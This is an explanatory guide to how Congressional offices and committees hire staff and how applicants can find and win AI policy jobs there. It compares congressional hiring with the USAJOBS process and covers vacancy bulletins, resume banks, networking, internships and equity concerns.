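# How Congress hires staff, and how to apply for AI policy jobs there

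## Why congressional jobs are not filled through USAJOBS

Senators, representatives and congressional committees hire their own staff to answer constituents, prepare hearings and work on legislation, including AI legislation. These jobs are not usually found on USAJOBS, the government's central jobs website, because it mainly lists civil service posts in the executive branch. Applicants are better off watching the vacancy bulletins that the House and the Senate each publish, and talking to people who work in congressional offices.

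Most federal civilian employees belong to the competitive service, the part of the civil service that hires through open competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) explains that this service includes executive-branch jobs unless they are specifically excepted, and legislative-branch jobs only if a statute specifically includes them. No statute includes the staff of members and committees. Congress began the system in 1883, with the Pendleton Act, to replace hiring by political affiliation and personal connection, but both remain ordinary grounds for hiring in its own offices. The Senate Employment Office, a nonpartisan office that helps senators and committees fill vacancies, tells applicants that hiring managers often want people who "exemplify the political and ideological interests of their Member". Managers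 may also consider ties to the senator's state, such as having lived, studied, worked or served in the military there, especially for entry-level jobs.

### Several hundred employers

According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Positions with Members and Committees*, an official page for job seekers, the House consists of several hundred separate employing offices: each member, each committee, the House's officers and its inspector general. The House employs about 10,000 people, more than half of them in Washington. The Senate has about 5,000 staff across 100 personal offices, one for each senator, and 24 committee offices.

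Members and committees in the House write their own job descriptions, set their own pay and hours, and screen, interview and select their own staff. The Senate Employment Office likewise cannot hire anyone and does not control pay or job requirements. Applicants must therefore apply to each office separately, though a rejection from one need not count against them at the next. The same title may also mean rather different work in different offices. The descriptions below follow common usage on Capitol Hill, not an official classification.

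| Job | Where | Usual work |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | Personal office | Entry-level work: phones, visitors and office administration |
| Legislative correspondent | Personal office | Drafts replies to constituents and supports the legislative staff |
| Legislative assistant | Personal office | Covers several policy issues (a "portfolio"), which may include AI |
| Legislative director | Personal office | Runs the legislative team |
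| Chief of staff | Personal office | Runs the whole office |
| Professional staff member | Committee | Policy specialist in the committee's subjects |
| Counsel | Committee | Lawyer who works on bills, hearings and investigations |
| Staff director | Committee | Runs the staff of the majority or the minority |

In a member's personal office, the chief of staff usually makes the hiring decision. For policy jobs, the legislative director often interviews candidates, and the member may meet the finalists or just approve the choice. Committees generally have two staffs, one for each party. The majority staff director hires on behalf of the chair, and the minority staff director on behalf of the ranking member, who is the minority party's senior member on the committee. These practices are customary, and an office can choose to hire differently.

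### A USAJOBS application, step by step

The executive branch hires very differently, as a recent vacancy shows. The Department of Commerce advertised for an export policy analyst in its Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, sets the hiring rules and has rewritten many of them since it and the White House issued a "Merit Hiring Plan" in May 2025.

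1. The agency approves and announces the vacancy. Under an executive order of October 2025, a strategic hiring committee in each agency must approve the filling of each post. Staff then confirm what the job involves and publish an announcement on USAJOBS. The Congressional Research Service lists 18 items that regulations require in it, among them the duties, starting pay, qualifications, closing date and basis of rating.

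2. The applicant checks eligibility. Commerce wanted a US citizen who could pass a drug test and obtain a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Some announcements shut outsiders out altogether. When the Department of Veterans Affairs advertised a senior congressional liaison post that closed in May 2026, it considered only permanent employees already in its own congressional affairs office.

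3. The applicant compares past work with the grade. The analyst post was at GS-13 on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. It called for 52 weeks of "specialized experience" equivalent to GS-12, which Commerce defined as analysing complex regulatory issues with minimal supervision and drafting reports and white papers on them for senior leaders. The experience could come from outside government, and from unpaid work. Commerce asked for no degree.

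4. The applicant sends a resume and answers a questionnaire before the closing date. The resume may not exceed two pages. Under OPM's *Agency Guidance on the Two-Page Limit on Resume Length* (2025), an applicant whose only resume is longer is ineligible, and the transition period for that rule ended on September 27, 2025. Commerce put it more gently, promising only to ignore everything after page two, but nobody should rely on that.

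5. The agency tests the applicant. Commerce used USA Hire, an online assessment of general competencies such as reasoning and reading comprehension, and then a review in which subject experts read the two-page resume and nothing else: no cover letter, no links. Veterans Affairs advised its own applicants to set aside at least three hours for USA Hire and warned that a score below the cut-off would end the application. Agencies used to lean on applicants' ratings of their own skills. OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026) reminds them that they are to phase out such ratings as a means of ranking people.

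6. Human resources staff send a list of names to the selecting official. This is the referral list, and it has nothing to do with the personal referrals common in Congress. Under the "rule of many", which OPM (2025) introduced in place of the old "rule of three", an agency may draw the line at a cut-off score, a fixed number of candidates or a top percentage. Agencies had until March 9, 2026 to comply in full. USAJOBS notifies applicants at four points: on receipt, after the check of minimum qualifications, on referral and on selection.

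7. The official makes a choice, and the hiring committee reviews it. OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) places that review before any tentative offer. The background investigation follows the offer, and for the Commerce post the clearance had to come through before the new analyst could start.

The Merit Hiring Plan also added four short essay questions, one of which asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. OPM (2026) clarified in the spring that agencies must include the questions for jobs from GS-5 to GS-15, except for internal promotions, but may not screen anyone out for leaving them blank. Skipping them could still hurt an applicant's chances, since any answers go into the package that the hiring committee reads before it approves a selection.

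### How the two systems differ for an applicant

The difference that matters most for a job search is that congressional offices don't have to advertise openings. An agency must publicly list a lasting competitive-service job if it wants outside applicants. The Senate's bulletin, by contrast, is a service to offices "choosing to advertise", and the House also lets each office decide whether to submit a vacancy. Even a careful reader of the bulletins will therefore miss some openings.

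The Commerce analyst also had to meet written minimum qualifications, and the manager could not hire anyone who fell short. A congressional office has no grade to match and no standard test to apply. It can choose a bright 23-year-old over someone with ten years in the field, or prefer a candidate who worked on the member's campaign. A technical specialist can therefore be hired without going through a federal rating process, but the office has no obligation to give credit for their expertise.

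Civil service hiring is slow. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* put the government-wide time to hire at 101 days in fiscal year 2024 and set a target of 80 days for 2026 and 2027. A congressional office can hire as soon as its manager decides, unless it wants a background check first. Some offices are slow too, but an applicant who needs a week to prepare a resume may find the job already filled.

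Jobs in Congress have traditionally been less secure than career agency jobs, but the difference has narrowed. House employment is at will, so an office can dismiss a staffer at any time for any lawful reason, and a personal office closes when its member leaves Congress. Career civil servants have traditionally had the right to appeal against dismissal. In 2026, however, a new category called Schedule Policy/Career took that right from many of those who work on policy, although they keep their competitive status (Consortium of Social Science Associations, *OPM Final Rule Expands Excepted Service, Raises Workforce Concerns*). In June President Trump placed about 8,000 posts in the category and gave agencies one week to reclassify them (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). By August agencies had begun to advertise jobs as Schedule Policy/Career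 or as planned for it (Wagner 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). Anyone comparing an AI policy job at an agency with one in Congress can check the announcement for that label before assuming that the agency job is safer.

Congress is the more open employer on citizenship, which surprises many people. The Commerce post was for US citizens only. For a paid job in the continental United States, the U.S. House of Representatives' *New Member Resume Bank* requires that a person fit one of four descriptions:

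- a US citizen;
- a lawful permanent resident who is seeking citizenship as federal immigration law (8 U.S.C. § 1324b(a)(3)(B)) outlines;
- a refugee or a person with asylum who has filed a declaration of intention to become a permanent resident and then a citizen when eligible;
- a person who owes allegiance to the United States, meaning a non-citizen US national.

The Senate applies the same list. A green card alone is not always enough, because the statute in the second item generally excludes people who fail to apply for naturalisation within six months of becoming eligible. A student or work visa does not meet any of the four descriptions. In practice, jobs that need a security clearance, including some committee posts on defence and intelligence, are open only to citizens.

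### Where the contrast breaks down

Some legislative branch jobs do appear on USAJOBS. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan agency inside the Library of Congress that writes analysis for members and committees of both parties, has used the site to recruit an analyst in emerging technology and advanced computing policy. The job involved writing reports and briefing congressional staff, and the ideal candidate would know the history of policy on artificial intelligence and "intelligent systems". Applicants built a resume on USAJOBS and answered a questionnaire, and those who advanced far enough had a structured interview. The person hired would serve a one-year probationary period. Like every job at the Library, it was in the excepted service, outside the competitive system, so applicants can't tell from a USAJOBS listing alone which hiring rules apply. A saved search for jobs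 like this is worthwhile for someone who wants to inform Congress on AI without working for a party.

Not every executive-branch job goes through the full sequence of tests and rankings either. Agencies can use "direct-hire authority" where candidates are scarce, and they have done so for AI jobs. In 2026 NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, used it to seek a manager for partnerships with leading AI companies at CAISI, its AI centre. NIST did not rate or rank applicants or give preference to veterans, and it said it would send everyone who met the minimum qualifications to the selecting official. The Office of Management and Budget's *Supervisory Program Analyst (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) was also a direct-hire vacancy, for a GS-15 post paying $169,279 to $197,200. The duties included reviewing proposed AI legislation and briefing members of Congress. The vacancy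 was open for nine days in June, and the budget office said it would also accept applications from job fairs and recruitment events. Without a ranking to narrow the field, the hiring manager's own judgment probably counts for more. This makes direct hiring somewhat closer to congressional hiring, although it still involves written qualifications and a public notice.

Political appointees are even further from the ordinary hiring process. A president's administration picks them to carry out its programme, without civil service examinations. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in October on appointees in Schedule G, a new category that the president created by executive order and OPM put into practice through guidance rather than a regulation. OPM must authorise any career service job offer to someone who has held a political appointment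 in the executive branch within the previous five years, and Commerce required applicants for its analyst job to disclose any such appointment.

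## The official bulletins and resume banks

The House and the Senate each run a nonpartisan service that publishes a bulletin of vacancies and keeps a resume bank. Neither service can hire anyone or require an office to advertise. The bulletins are more useful to most applicants, because each advertisement describes a real opening and explains how to apply. Applicants who submit a resume to a bank wait for an office to request it, which may never happen.

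### House channels

The House Vacancy Announcement and Placement Service, part of the House's Office of the Chief Administrative Officer, sends out the House Employment Bulletin, a weekly email of openings in member and committee offices. Anyone can subscribe by emailing the House's Office of Talent and Development. Candidates apply directly to the hiring office, usually by email. The bulletin's main weakness is that an office in a hurry may not wait for the next weekly issue.

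Offices can also post vacancies on the House Talent Marketplace, a careers website that the U.S. House of Representatives recommends to anyone looking for a job in a specific office. The House's LinkedIn page has job postings too, according to a flyer from the House Office of Talent and Development. The same office offers job seekers one-on-one resume reviews and mock interviews, which may be useful to an applicant who knows nobody on Capitol Hill.

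The House Resume Bank has a general posting for each of 14 job titles, from intern to chief of staff. Applicants can submit a resume to any that fit. The House gives these resumes to offices that request them, including offices that have not advertised a job, and interested offices contact applicants directly. The House deletes each resume after 90 days but emails a reminder first. The titles closest to policy work are legislative correspondent, legislative assistant and legislative director. There is no posting for a professional staff member or a counsel, so the bank is a poor way to find the committee jobs that might suit an AI specialist best.

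The U.S. House of Representatives has separate resume banks for members who won their first House election in November, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. It is using them to collect applications ahead of the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027. Someone already in the general bank should still apply separately.

### Senate channels

Older guides send applicants to the Senate Placement Office, now called the Senate Employment Office. It had its current name by the time it ran its *2022 Senators-Elect Resume Collection* (2022). The office is part of the Sergeant at Arms, which handles much of the Senate's administration and security.

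Senate Employment Office staff update the Senate Employment Bulletin in real time during business hours, so a new vacancy can appear on any working day. Each advertisement has a referral number. The *Senate Employment Bulletin* (2024) of July 26 instructed applicants to quote that number and send a separate resume for every job.

Some Senate offices advertise without naming the senator. Of the 19 newest advertisements in the July 2024 issue, six withheld the name, and all six came from Republicans. Applications for those jobs went to a shared address at the Employment Office. Applicants can tailor a cover letter only to the party, the region and whatever else the office discloses. One office narrowed the possibilities a good deal by describing its senator as a Republican on the Environment and Public Works Committee.

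To join the Senate Resume Bank, an applicant creates an online profile, fills in a questionnaire and uploads a resume. The Employment Office refers resumes to Senate offices that ask for them. Applicants should be able to start work within two weeks of registering, according to Handshake's *United States Senate Employment Office*, a profile on a jobs site for students. The Senate Employment Office's *Calendar of Events* (2026) reminds applicants that they must also resubmit the questionnaire every quarter to remain eligible for referral.

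People who register with the Resume Bank may get some advice on their resumes even if no senator's office asks for them. FreshGovJobs (2026), a site that reposts government vacancies, listed a job in February that included interviewing Resume Bank applicants and suggesting improvements to their resumes. The person hired would also help pass applications to newly elected senators. The Senate Employment Office will cover the collection of applications for senators-elect, the bulletin and the Resume Bank in an online session on December 9, 2026. In the 2022 cycle, the office wanted applicants to senators-elect who could start full-time work by January.

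### A Senate application from start to finish

The Senate Employment Office's *U.S. Senate Recruitment Roadmap* charts the usual hiring process. In July 2024, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders's office advertised for a legislative correspondent at $63,000 a year and preferred candidates with at least one or two years of relevant experience.

In the chart, candidates attend an information session, create a Resume Bank profile and work on building a professional network before any vacancy appears. They then find the advertisement in the bulletin and apply. Applicants for the Sanders job had to email a resume, a cover letter and a writing sample to the Employment Office, with the referral number in the subject line.

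The hiring manager then takes over, reads the resumes, and contacts the candidates of interest, typically for two or three interviews (one or two for an internship). Depending on the job, there may be a skills test. For a legislative correspondent, this would probably be a timed reply to a constituent's letter. The manager may also check references before hiring someone.

Each Senate office can change these steps and sets its own timetable. USAJOBS notifies unsuccessful applicants, but the chart includes no such step, so weeks of silence probably mean a rejection.

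### Party banks and other job lists

The parties keep their own resume banks, which the nonpartisan Senate Employment Office lists in *Congressional Employment Resources*. House Democrats have a resume bank and job board, and the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, has its own bank. House Republicans have House GOP Jobs and a bank run by the Republican Study Committee, a large group of House conservatives. Senate Democrats have a Diversity Initiative. The list includes no equivalent for Senate Republicans.

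According to House Republicans' *House GOP Jobs*, applicants for full-time work fill in a form on their education, experience and job preferences and attach a resume. Only a few senior staff in the offices of the Speaker, the majority leader, the majority whip and the Republican Conference can see these applications. These staff send resumes to member offices that need people. A resume from a leadership office may well get a closer look than one from the general House bank, but applicants cannot see which offices are hiring.

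Paid services such as Tom Manatos Jobs and Traverse Jobs sell access to lists of Washington openings, including some that don't appear in the official bulletins. There are also free lists, such as HillFaith's *Hill Staff News*, which has republished openings from CNCT, an app for congressional staff. One was for a research assistant on the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee, which handles a good deal of AI legislation. It makes sense to try the free lists before paying for one.

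### What a House bulletin contains

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Member and Committee Openings* (2026) for the week of May 11 had 17 advertisements. Fourteen came from members' personal offices, two from committees' Democratic staff and one from the House's Office of General Counsel. The table compares them with the 35 in *Member and Committee Openings* (2025) for the week of February 17.

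| Advertisements | May 11, 2026 | February 17, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 17 | 35 |
| From personal offices, naming the member | 14 of 14 | 20 of 22 |
| From Republican members or committee staff | 0 | 11 |
| Capitol Hill experience strictly required | 1 | 2 |
| Ties to the state or district preferred | 2 | 10 |
| AI named among the job's issues | 1 | 0 |
| Writing sample required | 7 | 15 |

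The AI job was in the office of Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat. She wanted a legislative assistant mainly for telecommunications, which she deals with on the Energy and Commerce Committee. The portfolio also included artificial intelligence, housing, labor and education, so an AI expert would have spent much of the week on other issues. The salary was $65,000 to $75,000. Candidates needed at least two to three years of experience on Capitol Hill or in relevant policy work, so people from outside Congress could qualify. The office preferred candidates who knew the two federal agencies that deal with telecommunications, the FCC and the NTIA.

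Searching the bulletins for "AI" would miss some relevant jobs. In February 2025 Representative Sarah McBride of Delaware sought a legislative assistant to cover her work on the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Her office didn't mention AI, but the job could easily have involved it. Her office also required previous legislative experience in a congressional office. The strict requirement in the May 2026 issue came from Representative Glenn Ivey of Maryland and was a little looser. He wanted at least two years as a "legislative aide or similar permanent staffer", which might include work in a state legislature. Most offices that mentioned Hill experience treated it as an advantage or accepted an alternative.

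A single issue is weak evidence about the job market. House Republicans placed no advertisements in the May bulletin but almost a third of those in the earlier issue. They may rely more on their own resume bank, or it may have been a quiet week. A bulletin also doesn't show who got the job, or whether the office had a favourite before it advertised.

The advertisements are numbered, which gives a rough idea of how many there are. The newest was number 152 on May 11, up from 130 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Member and Committee Openings* (2026) for April 20, or about seven new ones a week. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Member and Committee Openings* (2025) for September 1, 2025, the newest was number 286, or about eight a week. That suggests roughly 400 a year, in a House with about 10,000 employees. If even one employee in ten left each year, there would be about 1,000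 departures. The comparison is crude, since some of those employees work for House officers who recruit separately, and some offices promote from within or leave posts empty. Still, the gap is large enough that the bulletin is unlikely to be a complete list.

### State ties and party

The advertisements support the Senate Employment Office's advice about state ties and politics, though offices differ in how much weight they give each. Senator Edward Markey required ties to Massachusetts for a regional director in Boston, while Senator Tammy Baldwin's office called Wisconsin ties "a bonus" for a press internship in Washington. Twelve advertisements in the two House bulletins mentioned ties to the state or district, but none required them. Representative Jill Tokuda's office asked applicants to mention any ties to Hawaii in the cover letter. Mentioning such ties is good practice even when an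 office doesn't ask for them.

Politics matters for technical jobs too. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz sought a "conservative counsel or professional staff member" to cover energy policy for the Republican staff of the Commerce Committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal wanted a senior legislative assistant "committed to progressive values". People with Hill experience warn that switching parties later is hard, because an employee's references and contacts come mostly from one party. Applicants are better off choosing a party before they apply, even for an internship, and putting party ahead of home state if the two conflict.

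### How to use the channels

It helps to subscribe to the House bulletin, check the Senate's every working day, and put the renewal dates for both resume banks in a calendar. Joining the banks takes little effort, but it would be a mistake to stop applying for advertised jobs while waiting for a call.

Former staffers commonly advise applying within a day or two after an advertisement appears, since offices may stop looking once they have enough good candidates. The bulletins only partly support this advice. In the May 2026 issue, two offices set deadlines for the Friday of the same week, and four said they would review applications on a rolling basis. But four advertisements had numbers low enough to suggest they were at least three weeks old, and the February 2025 issue still included five numbered in 2024. Older advertisements are therefore worth a quick application after the new ones.

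Application instructions vary widely, and offices take them seriously. Many want a particular subject line or everything in one PDF. Representative Eric Sorensen's office asked caseworker applicants for a one-page letter commending a fictional postal worker, specified the margins and file name, and said it would not consider incomplete submissions. Senator Tim Kaine's office asked applicants for a research director and senior writer position to draft an op-ed of 500 to 800 words in his voice, without help from other people or AI tools. It did not require a cover letter.

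Four of the five policy jobs in the May 2026 bulletin required writing samples. It helps to have one or two ready, each no longer than a page or two, and to adapt them to the member's committees and state. Ivey's office allowed one page per sample for a correspondence job in 2025, and Representative Dan Crenshaw's allowed three for a legislative assistant job. A policy memo is usually a safer choice than an extract from an academic paper because it resembles the work. For Barragán's vacancy, a one-page memo on AI-generated robocalls, which the FCC regulates, would have been more useful than a thesis chapter on machine learning.

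## How personal contacts affect who gets hired

Congressional offices rely on personal contacts largely because a recommendation from someone they trust helps them decide quickly which resumes deserve attention. Offices typically receive between several hundred and several thousand applications a year, according to the Congressional Institute's *Surviving Inside Congress* (2024). The senior staff who read them have plenty of other work.

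Contacts can help an applicant at three points. They can tell the applicant about a job that the office hasn't advertised. After the applicant sends a resume, a contact can ask the hiring manager to look at it, which staffers call flagging. Before the office makes an offer, contacts can vouch for the applicant's work and character.

*Secrets From Capitol Hill's Back Rooms* (2014), by the congressional newspaper Roll Call, draws on conversations with about a dozen people involved in hiring. Some offices emailed job announcements to trusted colleagues, or to lists such as "Democratic House Chiefs", instead of public lists. One Democratic chief of staff avoided wide advertising because it would bring in 300 resumes that "all look the same". A Republican chief of staff who helped staff new members' offices went through hundreds of resumes from a job bank, but she gave the first interviews to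 people who came recommended.

### How far the strong claims hold up

Guides for job seekers often make stronger claims. The University at Buffalo's *The Beginner’s Guide to Landing a Job on Capitol Hill* (2022) claims that the best jobs "are rarely listed" and that offices have favourites before they post a vacancy. Some people with Hill experience say that applicants almost never get an interview unless somebody flags their resume.

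No one seems to have measured what share of congressional jobs go unadvertised. The House bulletin probably omits some jobs, but offices may advertise those elsewhere. More than a decade ago, a few people, most of them anonymous, told Roll Call that many House offices advertised none of their openings.

*Taking the Lead* (Hagedorn 2015), which surveyed 530 current and former policy staffers in the winter of 2013–14, comes closest to measuring the effect of personal contacts. It found that 35% had got their current job after someone recruited them or asked them to apply. Some of those jobs may still have been advertised, because an office can advertise a vacancy and also invite someone to apply. Around 60% of the respondents had already worked for another member or committee, so the figure probably reflects experienced staffers changing offices more than people getting their first jobs. Only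 9% of the current staffers who received the survey answered it. Hagedorn, a former Senate staffer, reached other former staffers by asking her old colleagues to pass the survey on, which may have brought in people with unusually good contacts.

The claim about favourites has better support. Roll Call's interviewees said that offices that advertised widely often had a candidate in mind. One chief of staff had already settled on an internal promotion but held a full search so that the member could see other options. Another office sorted through 600 applications and held several rounds of interviews before it promoted one of its own staff. An applicant can't tell from an advertisement whether the office already has a favourite, and a rejection may have little to do with the quality of the application.

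Some people get hired in Congress without a contact. For *Networking Not the Only Way to Land a Job in D.C* (2013), Roll Call reporters asked more than three dozen current and former staffers how they had started. Many had known no one, and "persistence and dumb luck" was a common explanation. Several thought they were unusual. Because they had all found jobs, their stories can't show how often applications without a referral succeed. A referral very likely improves an applicant's chances, but nobody seems to have compared similar applicants with and without one. People with referrals are often former interns, who might have done better anyway.

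The official advice also recommends networking, but in milder terms than the guides. The Senate Employment Office's *Guide to Networking*, updated in May 2023, calls networking "a critical component to working on the Hill" and lists access to possible jobs among its benefits. It doesn't claim that most jobs go unadvertised or that applicants need a referral. Still, the office publishes the Senate's vacancies and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the limits of its own bulletin.

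Contacts from a campaign matter most just after an election. Newly elected members typically bring a handful of people from the campaign or their previous job, according to Roll Call's *How to Land a Job Working for a New Member of Congress* (2014). A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, so offices forming this December should still have room for people the member has never met.

### Internships as a way in

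More than half of full-time congressional staff were once interns, according to the Congressional Capacity Survey, which political scientists ran from August to November 2017. LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey* explains that they sent questionnaires to 8,485 people and received 441 replies. The stated margin of error is 4.5 percentage points, but that doesn't allow for the possibility that the 5% who replied differed from everyone else. The survey also left out staff in state and district offices. In Roll Call's *Survey* (2018), 101 of 164 staffers, or 62%, had been interns. Together, the two results make "more than half" believable for Washington staff, at least in the late 2010s.

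In the Capacity Survey, most junior staffers who had not been interns had worked on the member's campaign or already had a personal connection to the member. An internship therefore partly substitutes for knowing someone. It gives the office a few months to see how the intern works, and the intern leaves with supervisors who can vouch for them. House hiring managers told Roll Call in 2014 that they considered current interns first for an opening. One former legislative director refused to fill entry-level jobs with anyone who had not interned on Capitol Hill.

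Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* uses House pay records to show that only 13% of interns since 2009 had stayed in the House or returned to it. Many interns never wanted a career there, and the figure leaves out those who went to the Senate, so the odds must be better for someone trying to get a job in Congress. But competition has grown. House members' offices had more than 5,750 interns in 2025, while the number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and similar aides fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574. That is more than three interns a year for every entry-level post, and most of those posts are already filled.

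For students who do intern, meeting people is a good use of the time. Fall and spring internships are usually less competitive than summer ones, and Awan found that offices now take interns throughout the year. Committee internships tend to involve more policy work but are harder to get.

Someone with several years of experience in AI or another technical field may not need an internship. Roll Call's interviewees said that offices often look beyond their own interns when a job requires specific experience or years of work in a policy area. One Senate legislative director wanted a legislative assistant who was familiar with Capitol Hill, but cared less about whether they had worked there. Experienced applicants can also gain experience inside an office through a congressional fellowship.

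### Whom to contact, and when

It is best to start making contacts before a suitable job appears. The Senate Employment Office warns that a Senate office may well refuse unsolicited visits, calls and emails from applicants once it has advertised a vacancy.

Applicants will find it easiest to start with former staffers, and with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or agencies who regularly deal with Congress. These people usually have more time than current staff, and asking them a clumsy question will do less harm. They can also say whether a resume looks right for a junior job or a more senior one. After a few conversations, applicants will be better prepared to approach current staffers, preferably ones who share their party and have the kind of job they want.

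Staff are more likely to reply to someone who shares their university, home town, former employer or policy interest. Constituents can also ask their own senator's office for an informational interview, a short conversation about someone's work that doesn't depend on a vacancy. Junior staff are worth meeting too. Average tenure on Capitol Hill is only 3.1 years, according to LegBranch's *New Report*, so a legislative correspondent could soon be in another office, with a say in its hiring.

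A cold email should explain the connection, show some knowledge of the recipient's work and ask for a small amount of time. This invented example is about as long as one should be:

> **Subject:** Purdue graduate interested in technology policy
>
> Dear Ms. Alvarez,
>
> I grew up in Fort Wayne and graduated from Purdue in May with a degree in computer science. I hope to work on technology policy in Congress, and I saw that you cover it for Representative Reed. Her bill on AI in hiring caught my attention because I spent last summer testing that kind of software.
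>
> Could you spare 20 minutes in the next two weeks to tell me how you got started and what the job is like? I can meet near your office or talk by phone.
>
> Thank you,
> Daniel Price

Most cold emails get no answer. One polite reminder after a week or so is reasonable, and then it is better to try someone else.

### The informational interview

The Senate Employment Office suggests allowing about 30 minutes, though a busy staffer may offer only 15. Before the meeting, it helps to read about the staffer's career and look up the member's committees, recent bills and press releases. The applicant should also be ready to describe their own background in less than a minute. Good questions are ones that the member's website can't answer:

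- What do you spend most of your day on?
- What would make someone with my background more competitive for a job like yours?
- How does your office usually find people when it has an opening?
- Which other offices are doing serious work on AI?
- Is there anyone else you think I should talk to?

The office advises applicants not to ask for a job, but they can say which kind of role interests them and that they would be glad to hear of openings. It also says that the meeting "should not be treated like a job interview", while people with Hill experience advise preparing as if it were one. These are compatible because the applicant asks the questions, but the staffer is still likely to form an opinion of them and may remember it when a colleague needs to hire.

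Applicants should send a thank-you note within a day or two of a conversation and mention something specific from it. After that, a short update every month or two is enough to stay in touch. They could share news of a new job or internship, or an article about something they discussed. A spreadsheet of names, dates and promised introductions will prevent embarrassing mistakes.

### Asking for a referral

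The best time to ask a contact for help is immediately after applying, since the hiring manager may start reading resumes within days. The request should be easy to agree to or decline. An applicant could write, "I've just applied for the legislative correspondent job in Senator Hill's office. Do you know anyone there, and would you feel comfortable passing on my resume?" The email should include the resume, the advertisement and two sentences on why the applicant suits the job, so that the contact can forward them.

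The best person to ask for a recommendation is a former supervisor whom the hiring manager also knows. Someone who met the applicant once for coffee can still flag a resume, but can't say much about their work. If the applicant's only contact is a recent acquaintance, it may be wiser to ask that person for advice about the office and let them offer to do more.

### One entry-level search

An anonymous staffer who found an entry-level job during the pandemic described spending about 20 hours a week on the search for three months, or roughly 260 hours. Most of that time went into contacting people, including nearly everyone the staffer knew from an earlier semester in Washington and strangers on LinkedIn with whom they had something in common. The staffer also checked the House and Senate bulletins every morning and tried to apply within 24 hours. They didn't say how many contacts, applications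 or interviews the search involved, so their success rate is unknown.

The job the staffer eventually got was not publicly advertised. They had emailed a contact about a different vacancy, and the contact mentioned an opening in their own office. The staffer interviewed the day after sending a resume and again four days later, then received an offer two days after that. The office never called the staffer's references.

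The staffer had been a B student with no academic honours, but they had a past internship with a congressional committee, a former legislative director willing to push their resume, and roots in the member's home state. They still regretted meeting individually with only about half of their colleagues during the internship and losing touch with people in other offices. They had to rebuild much of that network during the job search.

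### Does this favour people with money?

The same staffer had attended a fairly prestigious university with many graduates on Capitol Hill. Their parents had supported them through several unpaid internships and the job search. The main objection to hiring through contacts is that it rewards people who could afford to spend time in Washington without pay.

The evidence that money affects who can afford to intern is fairly strong. In Roll Call's 2018 survey, 72% of the former interns had been unpaid, and family had paid the rent for a third. Ravi Perry, who later chaired Howard University's political science department, recalled in Roll Call's *Racial gap persists among Capitol Hill interns* (2021) that he needed a part-time job to get through his unpaid internship.

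The first paid jobs don't always solve the problem. *Why Congress needs to invest in junior staff*, by the political reform group Issue One, reported that one in eight Washington staffers did not earn a living wage. Kirshenbaum's *Left out of the Room Where it Happens* notes that the share among staff assistants was 70% in 2022, though it may have fallen after House office budgets rose the following year. Kirshenbaum also interviewed 26 current and former senior staffers in 2022 about how they used scientific information. Without being asked, 22 of them brought up obstacles to working in Congress, and more than half of those 22 talked about money. One had earned $18,000 a year in a Senate office at the age of 21 and worked another 25 hours a week in a clothing shop. The sample was small and depended on participants recruiting people they knew, but they had all reached senior jobs, and staffers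 who left because they couldn't afford to stay might have had more to say about money.

People of colour held only 14% of senior posts in House members' offices in 2018, according to Roll Call's *Where am I?* (2021). None of these figures isolates the effect of referrals, because low pay and unpaid internships would narrow the field even if every office hired strictly on merit. Referrals probably narrow it further, since people tend to recommend others they have worked or studied with.

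Defenders of the practice reply that political work depends on trust. A staffer may hear what a member really thinks of a colleague, or negotiate over a bill in the member's absence. In Hagedorn's survey, 61% of policy staffers said their boss took their advice on new ideas most of the time. An office that gives people this much influence has good reason to look for discretion and commitment to the member's aims, which are hard to judge from a resume. The Congressional Institute adds that education, professional skills and results now count for more than they used to, though members still value political and local fit.

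This is a good argument for checking references and hiring former interns, but a much weaker one for interviewing people because they happen to have met the right staffer. An office learns little about a candidate's discretion from a brief conversation over coffee, and could learn more from a writing test and a call to a former employer.

### What paid internships and open advertising have changed

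In 2019 Congress created a fund that allows every House member's office to pay interns, and the Senate received similar funding. Paid internships have since become far more common, but only some interns are paid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices* (2025), so a student still needs to check. White students made up 76% of paid interns in 2019 but 56% of undergraduates nationally, while Black students made up 6.7% of paid interns but 14% of undergraduates, according to The Conversation's *Internships in Congress overwhelmingly go to white students*. Those figures cover only the first year of the funding, but they suggest that paying interns lowers the cost of an internship without changing how offices choose interns.

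Open advertising helps people without contacts find out about jobs. Few of the House advertisements described earlier strictly required Capitol Hill experience, so people who had never interned there could apply for most of the jobs. But an office that advertises can still interview its favourites first. For a student who can't afford to live in Washington, an internship in a member's district office may be a better start. It usually involves more work with constituents than with policy, but the student may be able to live at home, and their supervisor can later recommend them to the Washington office.

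## Finding and winning an AI policy job in Congress

Most people who work on AI in Congress also work on several other issues. In a personal office, AI usually falls to a legislative assistant, who may also cover telecommunications and housing, as in Representative Barragán's advertisement. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, published by the AI news site Transformer, Irwin (2026) reported in October that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. The article covered only members' own employees, so full-time AI specialists may work on committees, in the Senate or as fellows paid by outside organisations.

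Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to hire an AI fellow for the 120th Congress. Moran, who introduced a bill that would make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. In other offices, he told Irwin, AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". Other members may also hire AI fellows, but for now this is only one job.

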